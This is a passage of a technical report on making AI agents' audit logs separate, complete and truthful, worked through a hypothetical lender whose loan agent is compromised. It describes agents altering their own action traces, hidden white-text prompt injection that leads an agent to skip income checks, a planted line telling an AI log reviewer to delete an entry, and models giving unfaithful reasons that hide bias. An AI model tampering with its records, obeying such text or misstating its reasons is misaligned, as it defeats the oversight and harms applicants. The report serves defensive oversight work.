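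The arrangement fails if the server can bypass the gateway, for example with an old database password that a developer left on it. The lender should therefore block the server's connections to everything except the gateway, and set the database to accept requests only from the gateway. The gateway should also write its first entry before it forwards a request. If it waited for the reply, a crash in between could leave a payment with no entry.

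### Dividing duties and the AU-9 controls

Whoever administers the gateway and the store should not also run the agent. At the lender, the security team could manage the store, the engineers who maintain the agent could be denied access to it, and deletion could require both a security engineer and a compliance officer. The two-person rule works only if no third person can reset both passwords.

SP 800-53 covers these measures in control AU-9, on protecting audit information, and its seven optional enhancements. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists which of them the US government expects of the cloud services it uses. Class D contains the most controls of FedRAMP's three baselines.

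| Control | Requirement | FedRAMP baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9 | Protect records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion; alert staff to violations | B, C and D |
| AU-9(1) | Write to write-once hardware | None |
| AU-9(2) | Store records on a physically different system | D |
| AU-9(3) | Protect records with cryptography | D |
| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | C and D |
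| AU-9(5) | Require two people to move or delete records | None |
| AU-9(6) | Give some privileged users read-only access | None |
| AU-9(7) | Store records under a different operating system | None |

AU-9(2) is meant to ensure that a compromise of the audited system does not also compromise its records, which is close to the separation test. Only Class D includes AU-9(2), so AU-9 does not require a Class C service to keep its log on another machine. The organisation also chooses how often to copy its records, so a nightly copy would satisfy the wording and still leave all 18,000 of the lender's entries exposed at 14:00. AU-9(7) addresses the last row of the earlier table by requiring the records to be stored under a different operating system, since an attack on a flaw in one operating system will usually not work on another.

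The commentary in *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* counts log settings as audit information, so the control covers changing the retention period or switching off a log. The reason it gives for AU-9(4) is that privileged users who are under audit may block the auditing or change the records. *Critical Controls*, from New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC-NZ), recommends alerts for any change to log settings.

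Australian rules are stricter about timing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual (September 2026)* calls for organisations to send event logs to a central facility as soon as possible after the events occur, and to protect them from unauthorised modification and deletion. The word "unauthorised" weakens that protection, because a system treats anyone with a stolen administrator login as authorised. The Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* recommends storing logs on a separate or segmented network, backing them up, and letting only staff with a justified need delete them. Neither document expressly requires a different administrator, so the lender's second server could sit in its own network segment and still fail to protect the records.

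### Self-recording and independent recording

In 2026 tests, many AI agents were able to alter traces of their own actions that they could access. An agent that keeps its own log is therefore a risk even without a security breach.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents that addresses this. The latest version, 01, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It is an individual draft, meaning its author submitted it to the IETF and no working group has adopted it. The first version, from March, had no rules about who writes the log.

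The draft sorts agents into five trust levels, from L0, with no verified identity, to L4. At L0 and L1, an agent may write its own records, and the first entry should declare this. From L2 upwards, an independent component should write the records and sign them with its own key. This component could be, for example, a gateway, an outside monitoring system, or a "sidecar", a separate program that runs beside the agent and intercepts its actions. "Should" is weaker than "must" in internet standards, so even an L4 agent could still write its own records if there were a good reason.

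The three examples differ greatly in how separate they are from the agent. A sidecar usually runs on the agent's own machine, so an intruder with root access controls both. It could accurately be declared independent and still meet only the requirements of the table's first row. Sharif's reasoning that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records applies to a neutral outsider. If the lender operates the gateway, however, the gateway's owner has the same interests as the agent's owner.

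The draft is also inconsistent about signatures. In one part, the independent recorder signs with its own key, but under the instructions for checking a log, the verifier uses the agent's public key. A verifier who followed those instructions would reject every signature from a properly independent recorder. The author can fix this in the next version, but a lender that builds software from version 01 will have to choose which part to follow.

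In another internet draft, Hood (2026) requires keys to be kept separate. The platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge them without the platform's key. This protects the log from the agent, but from the firm behind the agent only if someone else runs the platform.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz divide the recording among everyone involved. In the September 2026 version of their draft, the user's system records the request, the agent records its decisions, and each outside service records the call as it arrived, rather than as the agent reported it. Two agents may also store their records with each other over their existing connection. In the lender's case, the bureau, the letter service and the bank would each hold part of the evidence. They acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record, or operators who all collude.

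### HANSARD

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) takes separation further than the other designs. It addresses the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects" by dividing the whole system in two. The execution side contains the agents, their tools and their memory, all of which are treated as untrusted. The evidence side stores and analyses the records and never accepts instructions from the text it captures. The two sides connect only through a boundary with five capture points. Each capture point has its own witness, a component that observes events and signs an account of them.

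| Capture point | What the witness would record at the lender |
|---|---|
| Model call | The application and bureau file sent to the model, and its proposal to refuse |
| Tool call | The requests to the bureau, the letter service and the loan database |
| Message between agents | A second agent's report on the applicant's employer |
| Write to memory | A note the agent saves for later applications |
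| Delegation | The agent's instruction to the second agent to check the employer |

The lender's gateway covers the first two rows. The other three matter because an intruder can influence an agent without calling any outside service. If the attachment to application 17,940 led the agent to save the note "applications from this address need no income check", the damage would appear in later decisions, and only the witness for memory would have recorded where it began. To help trace such damage, the boundary labels each piece of text with its source when it enters, and nobody can change the label afterwards. The record stores an agent's explanation of its own reasoning as a document, but the analysis does not treat it as evidence of what caused the action.

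The witnesses are not AI agents, so text that persuades a model has no effect on them. They keep their signing keys in a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. They also number their entries and continuously publish roots to a transparency log. If a witness ran on the agent's own server, an intruder with root access could not steal its key but might cut it off from the events it records, so the design depends on where the operator puts each witness.

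Sardianos and colleagues also consider a dishonest recorder who controls part of the logging system and can omit, reorder or invent entries. They conclude that no design can defeat this recorder within a single organisation. Separate witnesses at several organisations can only make the dishonesty visible as a contradiction between records, such as the bank's record of a payment and the lender's log.

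Some events bypass all five points. At the lender, the record would omit a manager's ordinary approval, and it would omit the policy check unless the agent called it as a tool. In the design by Sardianos and colleagues, the operator publishes a signed list before the system starts, showing which channels it captures and which it knows it does not. Investigators can then distinguish evidence that was never collected from evidence that has disappeared, and the design grades their findings accordingly. A channel the operator doesn't know about would appear in neither the list nor the record.

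HANSARD's designers call it "an architecture, not a system". Nobody has reported building it, so there are no measurements of how much it would catch or how much it would slow an agent down. Its best-supported point is that protecting storage is not enough if the suspect also controls what gets captured, as Dai and colleagues demonstrated with their false logs.

### The gateway as a target

A gateway is an attractive target because it holds the passwords for every service the agent uses. An intruder who took it over could make payments and suppress the log entries about them. A gateway that stores its own log fails the separation test, because an intruder who controlled it could damage both the agent's work and the record.

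The lender can reduce this risk but not remove it. The gateway should send each entry immediately to a store where it has only append permission, so that a takeover at 14:00 cannot affect the morning's entries. For entries made after the takeover, the lender would have to rely on the bank's and the bureau's records. A gateway is also easier to defend than an agent because it can run a small, fixed program with no language model and does not need to open attachments.

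The recorder can also break down. SP 800-53 has one control for shutting a system down when logging fails and another for switching to a backup logger, but none of FedRAMP's baselines includes either. The lender can shut its system down, since applications can wait in a queue for an hour. An agent that controls a hospital's ventilation has to keep running, so it would need the backup logger.

### Sensitive prompts in one place

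A central store of prompts would hold the incomes and debts of 18,000 people by 14:00. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its logging guidance that the tools companies use to search their collected logs attract intruders because they contain so much information. NCSC-NZ notes that logging copies sensitive content, and that the copies need the same protection as the original.

Sharif's answer is to forbid raw inputs and outputs in the log. Each record contains only hashes, and an operator who needs the text keeps it in a separate system with its own access controls. Kuehlewind and Birkholz likewise want a format in which the public log receives only a hash. But the applicant needs the contents of the bureau file, not just a hash, so the system that holds the text has to pass the separation test too.

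Encryption works better for text that somebody may need later. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting content to a particular auditor, so that neither the agent's server nor the store can read it back. A thief who copied the store could not read the content, but the lender's own staff could not search it either, so they would need a second, more limited set of records for everyday work. Even a bare hash in a public log reveals that an interaction took place and when.

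### Instructions hidden in the log

An exact copy of an input includes any hostile text in the original. The attachment to application 17,940 could contain an instruction for any AI system reviewing the log to skip or delete the entry. This is a realistic concern because the September 2026 edition of the Australian manual calls for organisations to use suitable AI models to help detect security events, and it recommends the logs of AI applications as one source for detection.

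Marking the text as untrusted isn't enough. Sardianos and colleagues cite research in which agents were still measurably influenced by content labeled this way. It is safer to limit what the reviewing AI can do. If it has read-only access, as in AU-9(6), and no tools for sending messages or changing settings, the hidden sentence can at worst make it overlook the entry. A person, or a simple search that doesn't use a language model, can still find it. Giving the AI reviewer permission to clean up old logs would recreate the problem from the firewall example in the part of the system that is supposed to be independent.

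### Cost and delay

Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether an operator could capture all five points at full working speed. Tallam's test software took less than 10 microseconds to decide whether to permit an action, but that excludes the time needed to send the request through another machine and store the record.

When the lender refuses an application, its system calls the model, the bureau, the letter service and the database. If the gateway added 5 milliseconds to each of these four calls, the decision would take 20 milliseconds longer. If the gateway also waited a tenth of a second per call for a store abroad to confirm the entry, the total delay would be 420 milliseconds, which an applicant would hardly notice. An agent that runs 10,000 commands one after another would take 50 seconds longer with the gateway alone and more than 17 minutes longer with the foreign store. Its operator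 might require confirmation only before payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

Storage is not a large expense either. Sharif's draft recommends at most 64 kilobytes per record. With one record before and one after each of the four calls, a lender operating 24 hours a day would produce at most about 45 gigabytes a day, and usually far less. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests filtering logs before they go to analysis tools, which often charge by volume. The lender should filter only the copy sent to those tools, because an investigator may later need an entry that looks worthless today.

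Staffing is the larger cost. Having separate administrators adds salaries and on-call rotas, and it slows repairs. A ten-person lender may have only one engineer, but it could still pay an outside firm to hold an append-only copy of its decision records, with a login that the engineer does not have.

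## Completeness: knowing whether entries are missing

An outside firm that holds a copy of the lender's records can show that nobody has changed the entries it received, but it cannot tell whether the server sent it an entry for every decision. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries in the log, while completeness means that no entries are missing, or that any gaps can be detected. Auditors of company accounts already test completeness separately, under a standard called ISA 315, and Zhao applies the same test to AI agents. An entry can also be present but lack enough detail, which Nian and colleagues measure separately from how many actions appear in a log.

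Zhao proves that no seal on a log can show that the log is complete. Suppose an agent makes two proper decisions in a day and logs both. If it had also made an improper decision and left it out, the log would be identical, including its signatures, hash chain and anchored roots. A rule that reads only this log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can never correctly confirm that every decision was proper.

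Reading the records carefully doesn't reveal omissions either. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether agents' records were faithful. The first model called 7 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. The second rejected 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so the models' verdicts didn't help find omissions.

### From "no entry" to "no decision"

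Suppose a regulator asks whether the agent approved a loan to a particular company director. The lender searches its log, finds nothing and answers no. That answer depends on four premises:

1. Every route by which the agent can act passes the recorder.
2. The numbering of the entries is unbroken.
3. The recorder was sound, so it wrote an entry for everything that passed it.
4. Storage lost nothing that the recorder wrote.

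Some products leave certain requests out of their logs by design. HashiCorp's Vault is a program that stores passwords for other software. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* lists 16 kinds of request that never reach Vault's log, including the one that locks the whole store. An auditor who finds no entry for that request therefore cannot conclude that nobody locked the store. With the published list, the auditor can at least identify which kinds of request the log cannot rule out.

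Entries can also be missing when a route passes through the recorder, because one entry may cover several actions. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) gave an agent a tool that runs a script of many operations in a single call. Theodoro expected the agent to use the tool for 5% to 30% of its actions, but the agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions. The logs contained one entry per script, regardless of how many operations the script performed.

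If the lender's numbering jumps from 17,939 to 17,941, an entry is missing, and it could be the director's loan. Unbroken numbering is much weaker evidence that no entries are missing, because the intruder suppressed a €20,000 approval without leaving a gap.

Dai and colleagues found an unsound recorder in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. When the researchers ran the software as released, 19 of 28 records lacked calls the model had made. The entries in those records were all true, with no sign that any were missing.

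Storage can lose entries long after the recorder has written them, as it did with DigiNotar's missing certificate. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that loses an hour of its permission records while moving them to new storage. An auditor finds no permission for an email sent in that hour. The correct verdict is "undecidable", because the permission may have been among the lost records.

### Numbers and heartbeats

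Sequence numbers are more useful for finding missing entries when they come from outside the recorder. Suppose the lender's intake system numbers each application on arrival, the bank numbers each payment, and the log copies both numbers. If the intruder deletes the refusal of application 15,600, the log has a gap at that number. The €20,000 request never passed through the intake system, so it leaves no gap in the application numbers. But the bank numbered the payment, say 212, and the log skips from 211 to 213. The intruder could write false numbers into the log, so the lender should also compare its daily total with the bank's.

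HANSARD's witnesses number their entries separately for each channel, and Sardianos and colleagues point out that a missing entry leaves a visible gap as soon as the next one arrives. On a quiet channel that may take hours, and if the missing entry is the last one, no gap ever appears. An action on a channel without a witness gets no number.

Theodoro simulated losses from complete logs to test how well the true number of actions can be estimated from gaps in the numbering. When records disappeared one by one, the estimated range included the true number in 94% of trials. When they disappeared in blocks of 12, it never did. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers, the range included the true number in 0.2% of trials. Counting gaps therefore works for scattered losses but not for outages or bypasses.

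A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder writes at regular intervals even if nothing has happened. If the lender's recorder sends one to its auditor every ten seconds, a log that stops at 13:58:59 looks suspicious within ten seconds, while an ordinary quiet spell doesn't, because the heartbeats continue. Heartbeats would have exposed the eight-hour silence on DigiNotar's server the same day if someone outside had been watching for them. They can't be used to detect a single entry missing between two beats. From 14:00 the intruder can also keep the heartbeats going while suppressing all other entries.

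### Recording before acting

Suppose the agent approves application 9,000 and the bank pays out €7,000, but the power fails before the recorder saves the entry. After the restart, the log ends at entry 8,999, and the recorder gives the number 9,000 to the next decision. The payment is missing from the log even though no intruder tampered with it.

As at the gateway, the remedy is to save the intention before acting ("pay €7,000 for application 9,000") and the result afterwards. The log would then contain an intention with no result, and the lender would know to ask the bank. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) makes this a rule for every harness, and Joshi's own harness passed its tests of the rule.

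An entry that records an intention but no outcome doesn't show whether the action happened. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, identifies five intervals between recording an intention and recording its outcome in which a crash could occur. In some, the agent has not yet contacted the other service, while in others the service may already have acted. These intervals were identified by reading the code, not by crash testing. *Agent libOS* (2026) adopts the rule that a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process never counts as evidence that an action did not happen.

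*Nexus* (2026) reports a test in which researchers crashed an agent during a six-stage task. An outside service kept its own record of each stage, and the crash came just after the service had saved stage three, before the agent could record it. Without a journal of its progress, the restarted agent repeated earlier stages. With a journal that paused the task when a result was unknown, nothing further happened until someone explicitly ordered a retry. Such a journal would keep the lender from paying the €7,000 twice, as long as staff check with the bank before they order the retry.

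The recorder should save refused requests too. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, requires signed records of denied and deferred actions as well as allowed ones.

Recording before acting protects against crashes and honest faults. An intruder who controls the recorder can suppress the intention along with the result.

### Receipts kept by applicants

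A receipt is a signed statement that a decision has been recorded, given to the person who asked for the decision. The lender could send one with each letter, containing the application number, the time and the entry's hash. If the intruder deletes entry 15,600, the applicant can use her receipt to show that the entry is missing. She can also use it to show that the restored snapshot from 13:00 is incomplete. Its 14,400 entries are numbered without gaps, but they end more than a thousand decisions before hers.

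Receipts reveal missing entries only if the people holding them have a reason to complain. The intruder, who sent application 17,940, may hold a valid receipt but will never present it. The €20,000 loan has no honest applicant who could complain. Someone whose loan went through smoothly will probably throw the receipt away.

Who signs the receipt also matters. *Notarized Agents* (2026) contrasts its approach with Agent Receipts, an existing open specification in which the agent's own platform signs, so the operator holds the key. In *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives the action signs instead. In the lender's case, the bank would sign a receipt for the payment instruction. An intruder on the lender's server could not forge that signature but could delete the lender's copy of the receipt, so the bank should send another copy elsewhere.

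### Comparing the log with outside records

Comparing the log with records held elsewhere, such as the bank's statement or the bureau's list of queries, can reveal omissions that the lender never planned for. The comparison proves that something is missing but may not prove what. In one of Zhao's hypothetical cases, a firm's signed log contains three emails from its agent and passes every check, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have used the account. Nobody can tell which of these happened unless the gateway also records which program sent each email.

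Dai and colleagues tested the method on 84 agent runs. They kept a ledger, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model and of the processes the harness started. They then compared the ledger with the record. Items found only in the ledger were omissions, and those found only in the record were inventions or rewrites. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate changes, including 29 of 30 omissions. The model supplier had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the ledger exactly. The lender could ask its model supplier for the same evidence.

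Comparing records requires a shared identifier. If the lender pays out €12,000 twice in one afternoon, the amount alone cannot show which payment lacks an entry. In Theodoro's simulations, matching records by exact identifier gave a range that included the true number of actions about 95% of the time in both test settings. Matching them by what the action did lowered this to 89% in one setting and 40% in the other.

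Some actions may be missing from every record. Theodoro estimates their number with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose that after an outage, 800 changes to loans appear in both the gateway's log and the loan database. Another 100 appear only in the log, because later changes overwrote them in the database, and 40 appear only in the database. The log therefore caught 800 of the 840 changes that the database shows. If it caught the same share of the overwritten ones, the number missing from both is:

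40 × 100 ÷ 800 = 5

Theodoro tested this on a system whose logging components actually crashed and restarted. The estimated range included the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, most apparently because a laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery. Counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too low to show that the method meets its 90% target. When Theodoro removed the record of end results, equivalent to the loan database, and used only the two activity logs, the range included the true number in 10 of 277 runs. The same outage had affected both logs, so comparing them revealed little about the entries missing from both.

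The estimate assumes that actions missing from the logs are as likely to be visible in the database as any others. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final database could not show, the estimated range contained the true value 19% of the time, and the output gave no warning. An intruder who hides selected actions deliberately violates this assumption, so the lender should use the method after an outage but not after a break-in.

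The table applies each method to four omissions. In the last column, a manager pays the loan directly through the bank's website.

| Method | Refusal 15,600 deleted | €20,000 approval suppressed | Payout 9,000 lost in a crash | Loan paid through the bank's website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from the intake system | Reveals it | Misses it | Reveals it | Misses it |
| Numbers from the bank | Misses it, since no money moved | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
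| Heartbeats | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals only the interruption | Misses it |
| Intention, then result | Misses it if both are gone | Misses it | Reveals it, but not the outcome | Misses it |
| Applicant's receipt | Reveals it if she presents it | Misses it | Reveals it only if the lender sent one before the crash | Misses it |
| Comparison with outside records | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |

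The bottom row looks best because every example reached an outside service. If the agent refused an applicant without querying the bureau or sending a letter, only the intake system's number or the applicant's complaint would reveal the missing entry.

### Answering before the record is safe

If the server sends a receipt before the entry is safely on disk, the receipt is weak evidence that the entry was kept. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while, and a power failure during that time erases it. The program can wait for the operating system to confirm that the data have reached the disk, which is called synchronising, but then every request has to wait too. Beshane (2026) states in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no system can both answer before saving anything and guarantee that its record survives a crash.

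RuntimeGuard-AI V2 is a smaller replacement for Beshane's earlier system, RuntimeGuard-AI, whose released software did not reproduce its published performance figures. V2 checks a request against a policy, gives the decision the next number, appends the record and returns a signed receipt. A field in the receipt shows whether the record was safely on disk at that moment. In buffered mode, the system responds without synchronising, and the field reads "false". In the two synchronised modes, it responds only after the operating system confirms the write.

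Beshane measured the cost on one Apple computer, with four workers sending requests of 2,048 bytes.

| Mode | Median time | 99th percentile | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check alone | 0.9 µs | 3.1 µs | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered evidence | 142 µs | 238 µs | 27,193 |
| Synchronised data | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Full synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Synchronising makes the system more than a hundred times slower than buffering. Most of the 16 milliseconds is queuing time, because the system saves one record at a time to keep a single unbroken sequence. The median was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, while requests per second hardly changed. At one decision per second, the lender would wait about 4 milliseconds, so it has no reason to choose buffered mode. An agent platform that handles thousands of requests a second would need to group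 records or split them into several sequences.

If a write fails, V2 stops instead of skipping a sequence number. When it restarts, it discards an incomplete final record, but it will not open the log if a complete record is damaged or the sequence has a gap. Checking and sorting 100,000 records took just under a second.

A V2 receipt proves that somebody with the signing key acknowledged a particular record. It does not prove that the model ran, that the policy code worked correctly or that the approved action took place. V2 accepts the model's name, the user's identity and the time from the calling program without checking them. A request that bypasses V2 gets no receipt, and an intruder with the key can sign two conflicting histories. The assurance that a record is "safely on disk" depends on the disk reporting its writes correctly, and it does not show that a second copy exists. The restored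 snapshot from 13:00 would also pass the restart check.

### Several writers and one file

V2's queue is worth its overhead because records can be lost without it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions and records every step in a shared file. The file was complete when the system handled one action at a time, but when several programs wrote to it at once, records disappeared without an error message.

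| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

No intruder caused these losses. Losses like these can occur when two programs find the end of a file at the same moment and write to the same place. The test also left 12 torn lines, and an auditor would not have noticed those either, because the software that read the file silently skipped damaged lines. Jing fixed the losses by letting only one program write at a time and synchronising each record. In five repetitions with up to eight writers, nothing more went missing, though each write took about 4.5 times as long.

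The lender would run into this problem when it started a second agent for a busy afternoon. At one decision per second each, the agents' writes would collide less often than those of programs writing continuously, but the lender would still get no warning. Operating-system loggers that drop messages under load have a similar weakness. The lender can test for lost entries before going live by having several agents record a known number of decisions and counting the entries.

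### Stopping or continuing without a log

A full disk or a crashed log collector can stop recording altogether. The operator then has to choose whether the system keeps making decisions.

Vault does not answer requests when none of its logs can record them. HashiCorp explains that ignoring the failure would create a way to attack. If the lender's agent kept running without a log, an intruder could fill the disk to stop the logging, then steal money without having to alter any entries.

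If a system stops whenever it cannot write to its log, an intruder can shut it down by blocking those writes. Windows has a setting that shuts a computer down when it cannot write to its security log, and Microsoft warns that an attacker could flood the log to force a shutdown. At the lender, someone without a login could submit applications with enormous attachments until the disk was full and lending stopped. An intruder might do this several times, wait for annoyed staff to turn off the shutdown rule, and then break in.

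A second log reduces the risk of stopping but doesn't remove it. Vault can write to several logs and needs only one write to succeed. However, if one log hangs without returning an error, Vault waits for it even though the others work. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that adding another log at that point does not help, so the operator has to repair the stuck one.

ATO Pathways' *SQL Server must by default shut down upon audit failure*, a copy of a security rule for a widely used database, calls for an immediate shutdown unless staying available matters more than keeping a complete record. The lender can choose separately for each kind of action. Its agent could keep accepting and queuing applications but pay out nothing until recording works again, since an unrecorded payment may be a theft and a late loan is only an inconvenience. Limiting attachment sizes and reserving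 disk space for the log would make it harder for an attacker to force a stoppage.

Operators should also test whether the system stops. Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, for example by making its log unwritable, and it failed safely in 87.5% of these tests. The measured rate once fell to 81.2% because a software update had silently disabled one of the deliberate faults, so the test itself needed checking.

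None of this helps after 14:00 if the rule runs on the server that the intruder controls, because the intruder can remove it. The gateway should enforce the rule instead, by holding each payment until the separate store confirms that it has the entry. The intruder then can't make an unrecorded payment, provided that the gateway is running the software it is supposed to run. Remote attestation can help to verify this.

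## Truthfulness: why an intact record can still be false

A record is truthful if it matches what happened. Signatures and anchors show that nobody has changed an entry since a certain time, and completeness checks show that no entry is missing. An entry that was false when the server wrote it passes all these checks.

### Three misleading entries

At 14:10:00, ten minutes after the break-in, an accomplice of the intruder submits application 18,600. The accomplice earns €3,000 a month and, according to the credit bureau, already repays €1,400. The new loan would add €240, bringing repayments to 55% of income. The intruder swaps the bureau's file for one that shows repayments of €200, which lowers the total to 15%, and the agent approves the loan. The server signs the entry with its real key, and the next published root covers it. Forward integrity doesn't protect this entry because it was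 written after the break-in.

Application 12,000 arrived at 12:20:00, before the server was compromised. Its payslip shows an income of €4,000, but the customer earns half that. The payslip also contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to treat it as verified, so the agent skips its usual check with the employer and approves the application. The entry accurately records the payslip's fingerprint, the income the agent used, and total repayments of €940, or 23.5% of that income. Repayments are actually 47% of the customer's real income, well over the lender's cap. The entry is truthful about the decision, but anyone who takes the €4,000 as the customer's real income will be wrong. If the lender kept the payslip, an investigator can still find the hidden instruction.

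A version label can be wrong without any attack on the lender. Every entry names the model the lender pays for, but the lender's software copies that name from its own settings and cannot detect which model the provider actually runs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how providers might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or reroute requests to another version when the requested one is busy. Similarly, the lender's policy check might still be running version 11 from memory after the label has changed to version 12.

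Customers can use statistical tests to check whether a provider has substituted another model, but *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies occasional substitution as the hard case. A provider that used a different model for one request in 50 would mislabel 72 of the lender's decisions an hour. The test also has to allow for legitimate differences in how providers run the same model. Even a successful test would show only that the provider sometimes substitutes models, not which model refused a particular applicant.

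### The model's stated reasons

The lender could have the model write out its reasons and store them with each decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls such an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how those factors relate. An explanation can be logical and persuasive but still unfaithful, as when a person justifies a decision after making it for other reasons.

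Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such failures in loan decisions, among other tasks. They gave models pairs of applications that differed in one detail and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model mentioned that detail as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said they belonged to a minority religion. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the applicants had identical finances, but the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. Someone who read only one of the two answers would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part.

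The applications were synthetic, and the seven models in the study are no longer the newest. Results from other research vary widely. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint said so less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's tests of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness also depends on the task. The lender therefore can't rely on a score from somebody else's test.

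Stated reasoning arguably deserves more weight on hard problems, where a model may need the written steps to reach an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that even necessary steps may leave out some of what the model used. A loan decision is also a weak example of a hard problem, since a model can tell that 44% is more than 40% without lengthy written reasoning.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this text out of the record. Sardianos and colleagues keep it but class it as "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony". The text reliably shows what the model wrote, which can help an investigation. If the reasons given for approving application 12,000 include "payslip already verified", an investigator has good cause to open the payslip. To show that the hidden sentence caused the approval, the investigator would have to remove it and run the decision again.

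### Remote attestation

Remote attestation can establish which software was running, both on the gateway that records the agent's calls and on the server that runs the model. It relies on processors that can run a program in an isolated area that even the operating system can't read or modify. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program's initial code and configuration, known as a measurement.
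2. The auditor sends a random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

The random number prevents an intruder from presenting an old report as a new one.

A model provider can use this method without revealing its model. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server software is public and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are secret. The attested server computes a hash of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the signed evidence. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further and links the model to a particular input and output by signing:

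H(prompt, attested input, attested model, output)

If the provider supported this, each of the lender's entries could include evidence of which model produced the output. An entry that named the wrong model would then fail the check.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is any good. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a measurement is reassuring only if somebody has audited the source code and can rebuild the same program from it. The auditor's checking software also has to be correct. A measurement taken at launch won't change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running program. An attested recorder can also sign an accurate account of a false input. If the intruder gives it the bureau file with repayments of €200, it will record that figure.

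### Binding a decision to the policy text

The lender can prevent a wrong policy label without special hardware. In Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2, each policy carries a hash of its source text, and the policy check runs that same text. A program that calls the check therefore can't label a decision "version 12" while applying version 11. The lender also has to keep the source text.

This protects against mistakes and against dishonest programs that call the checker, but not against an intruder who replaces the checker. A false checker could apply any rule and still record the hash of version 12. The hash covers only the fixed rules, so the entry needs a separate hash of the model's prompt.

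### Replaying a decision

An investigator can also repeat a decision from its stored inputs and settings. Sardianos and colleagues propose storing the random seed, the sampling settings, hashes of the model version and every response from an outside tool. During the replay, the agent receives the bureau's stored file instead of requesting a new one, and no letters or payments go out. The investigator can then change one thing at a time, for example by deleting the hidden sentence from the payslip.

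Replaying a decision works only if the same model is still available and behaves the same way. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) gave 32 fixed financial cases to four versions of Claude Opus released over 185 days. The second version reproduced all the original decisions, but agreement later fell to 90.6%. Decisions changed on different sets of cases in the third and fourth versions, so a bank couldn't have used the overall rate to identify which old decisions to recheck. Conventional credit models have this problem too. In another of Han's experiments, a routine update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold.

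Providers can also withdraw the settings that a replay needs. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words, and investigators usually set it to zero for a replay, but Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set it. Even a fixed release may produce different decisions from run to run. Han found one different decision in 320 runs of a hosted model pinned to a dated release with temperature zero, and one in 960 runs of Claude Opus 5 with its default settings. In the Claude run, a clear approval became a referral to a person, with a reasonable explanation that cited a single late payment. Han treats these results as proof that variation happens, not as estimates of how often.

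Such variation arises partly because servers handle many requests together, which can change the order in which the processor adds up rounded numbers. The tiny differences that result can lead the model to choose another word. A small local model in Han's tests gave the same decision in all 320 runs, and *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports fully consistent output from two small models on financial tasks at temperature zero. A lender that expects to replay decisions years later could therefore run a model it can keep, though that model might be weaker. For hosted models that change without notice, Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim from replay.

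An agent can repeat a decision without reaching it in the same way. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested one setup that made the same decision in every trial on 84% of cases but called its tools in the same order every time on only 26%. A system can also be consistent because it no longer distinguishes between cases. When Han chained forty agents together, they escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including ones that a single agent would clear.

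A successful replay also can't expose false inputs. If an investigator replays application 18,600 with the intruder's version of the bureau file, the model will approve it again.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

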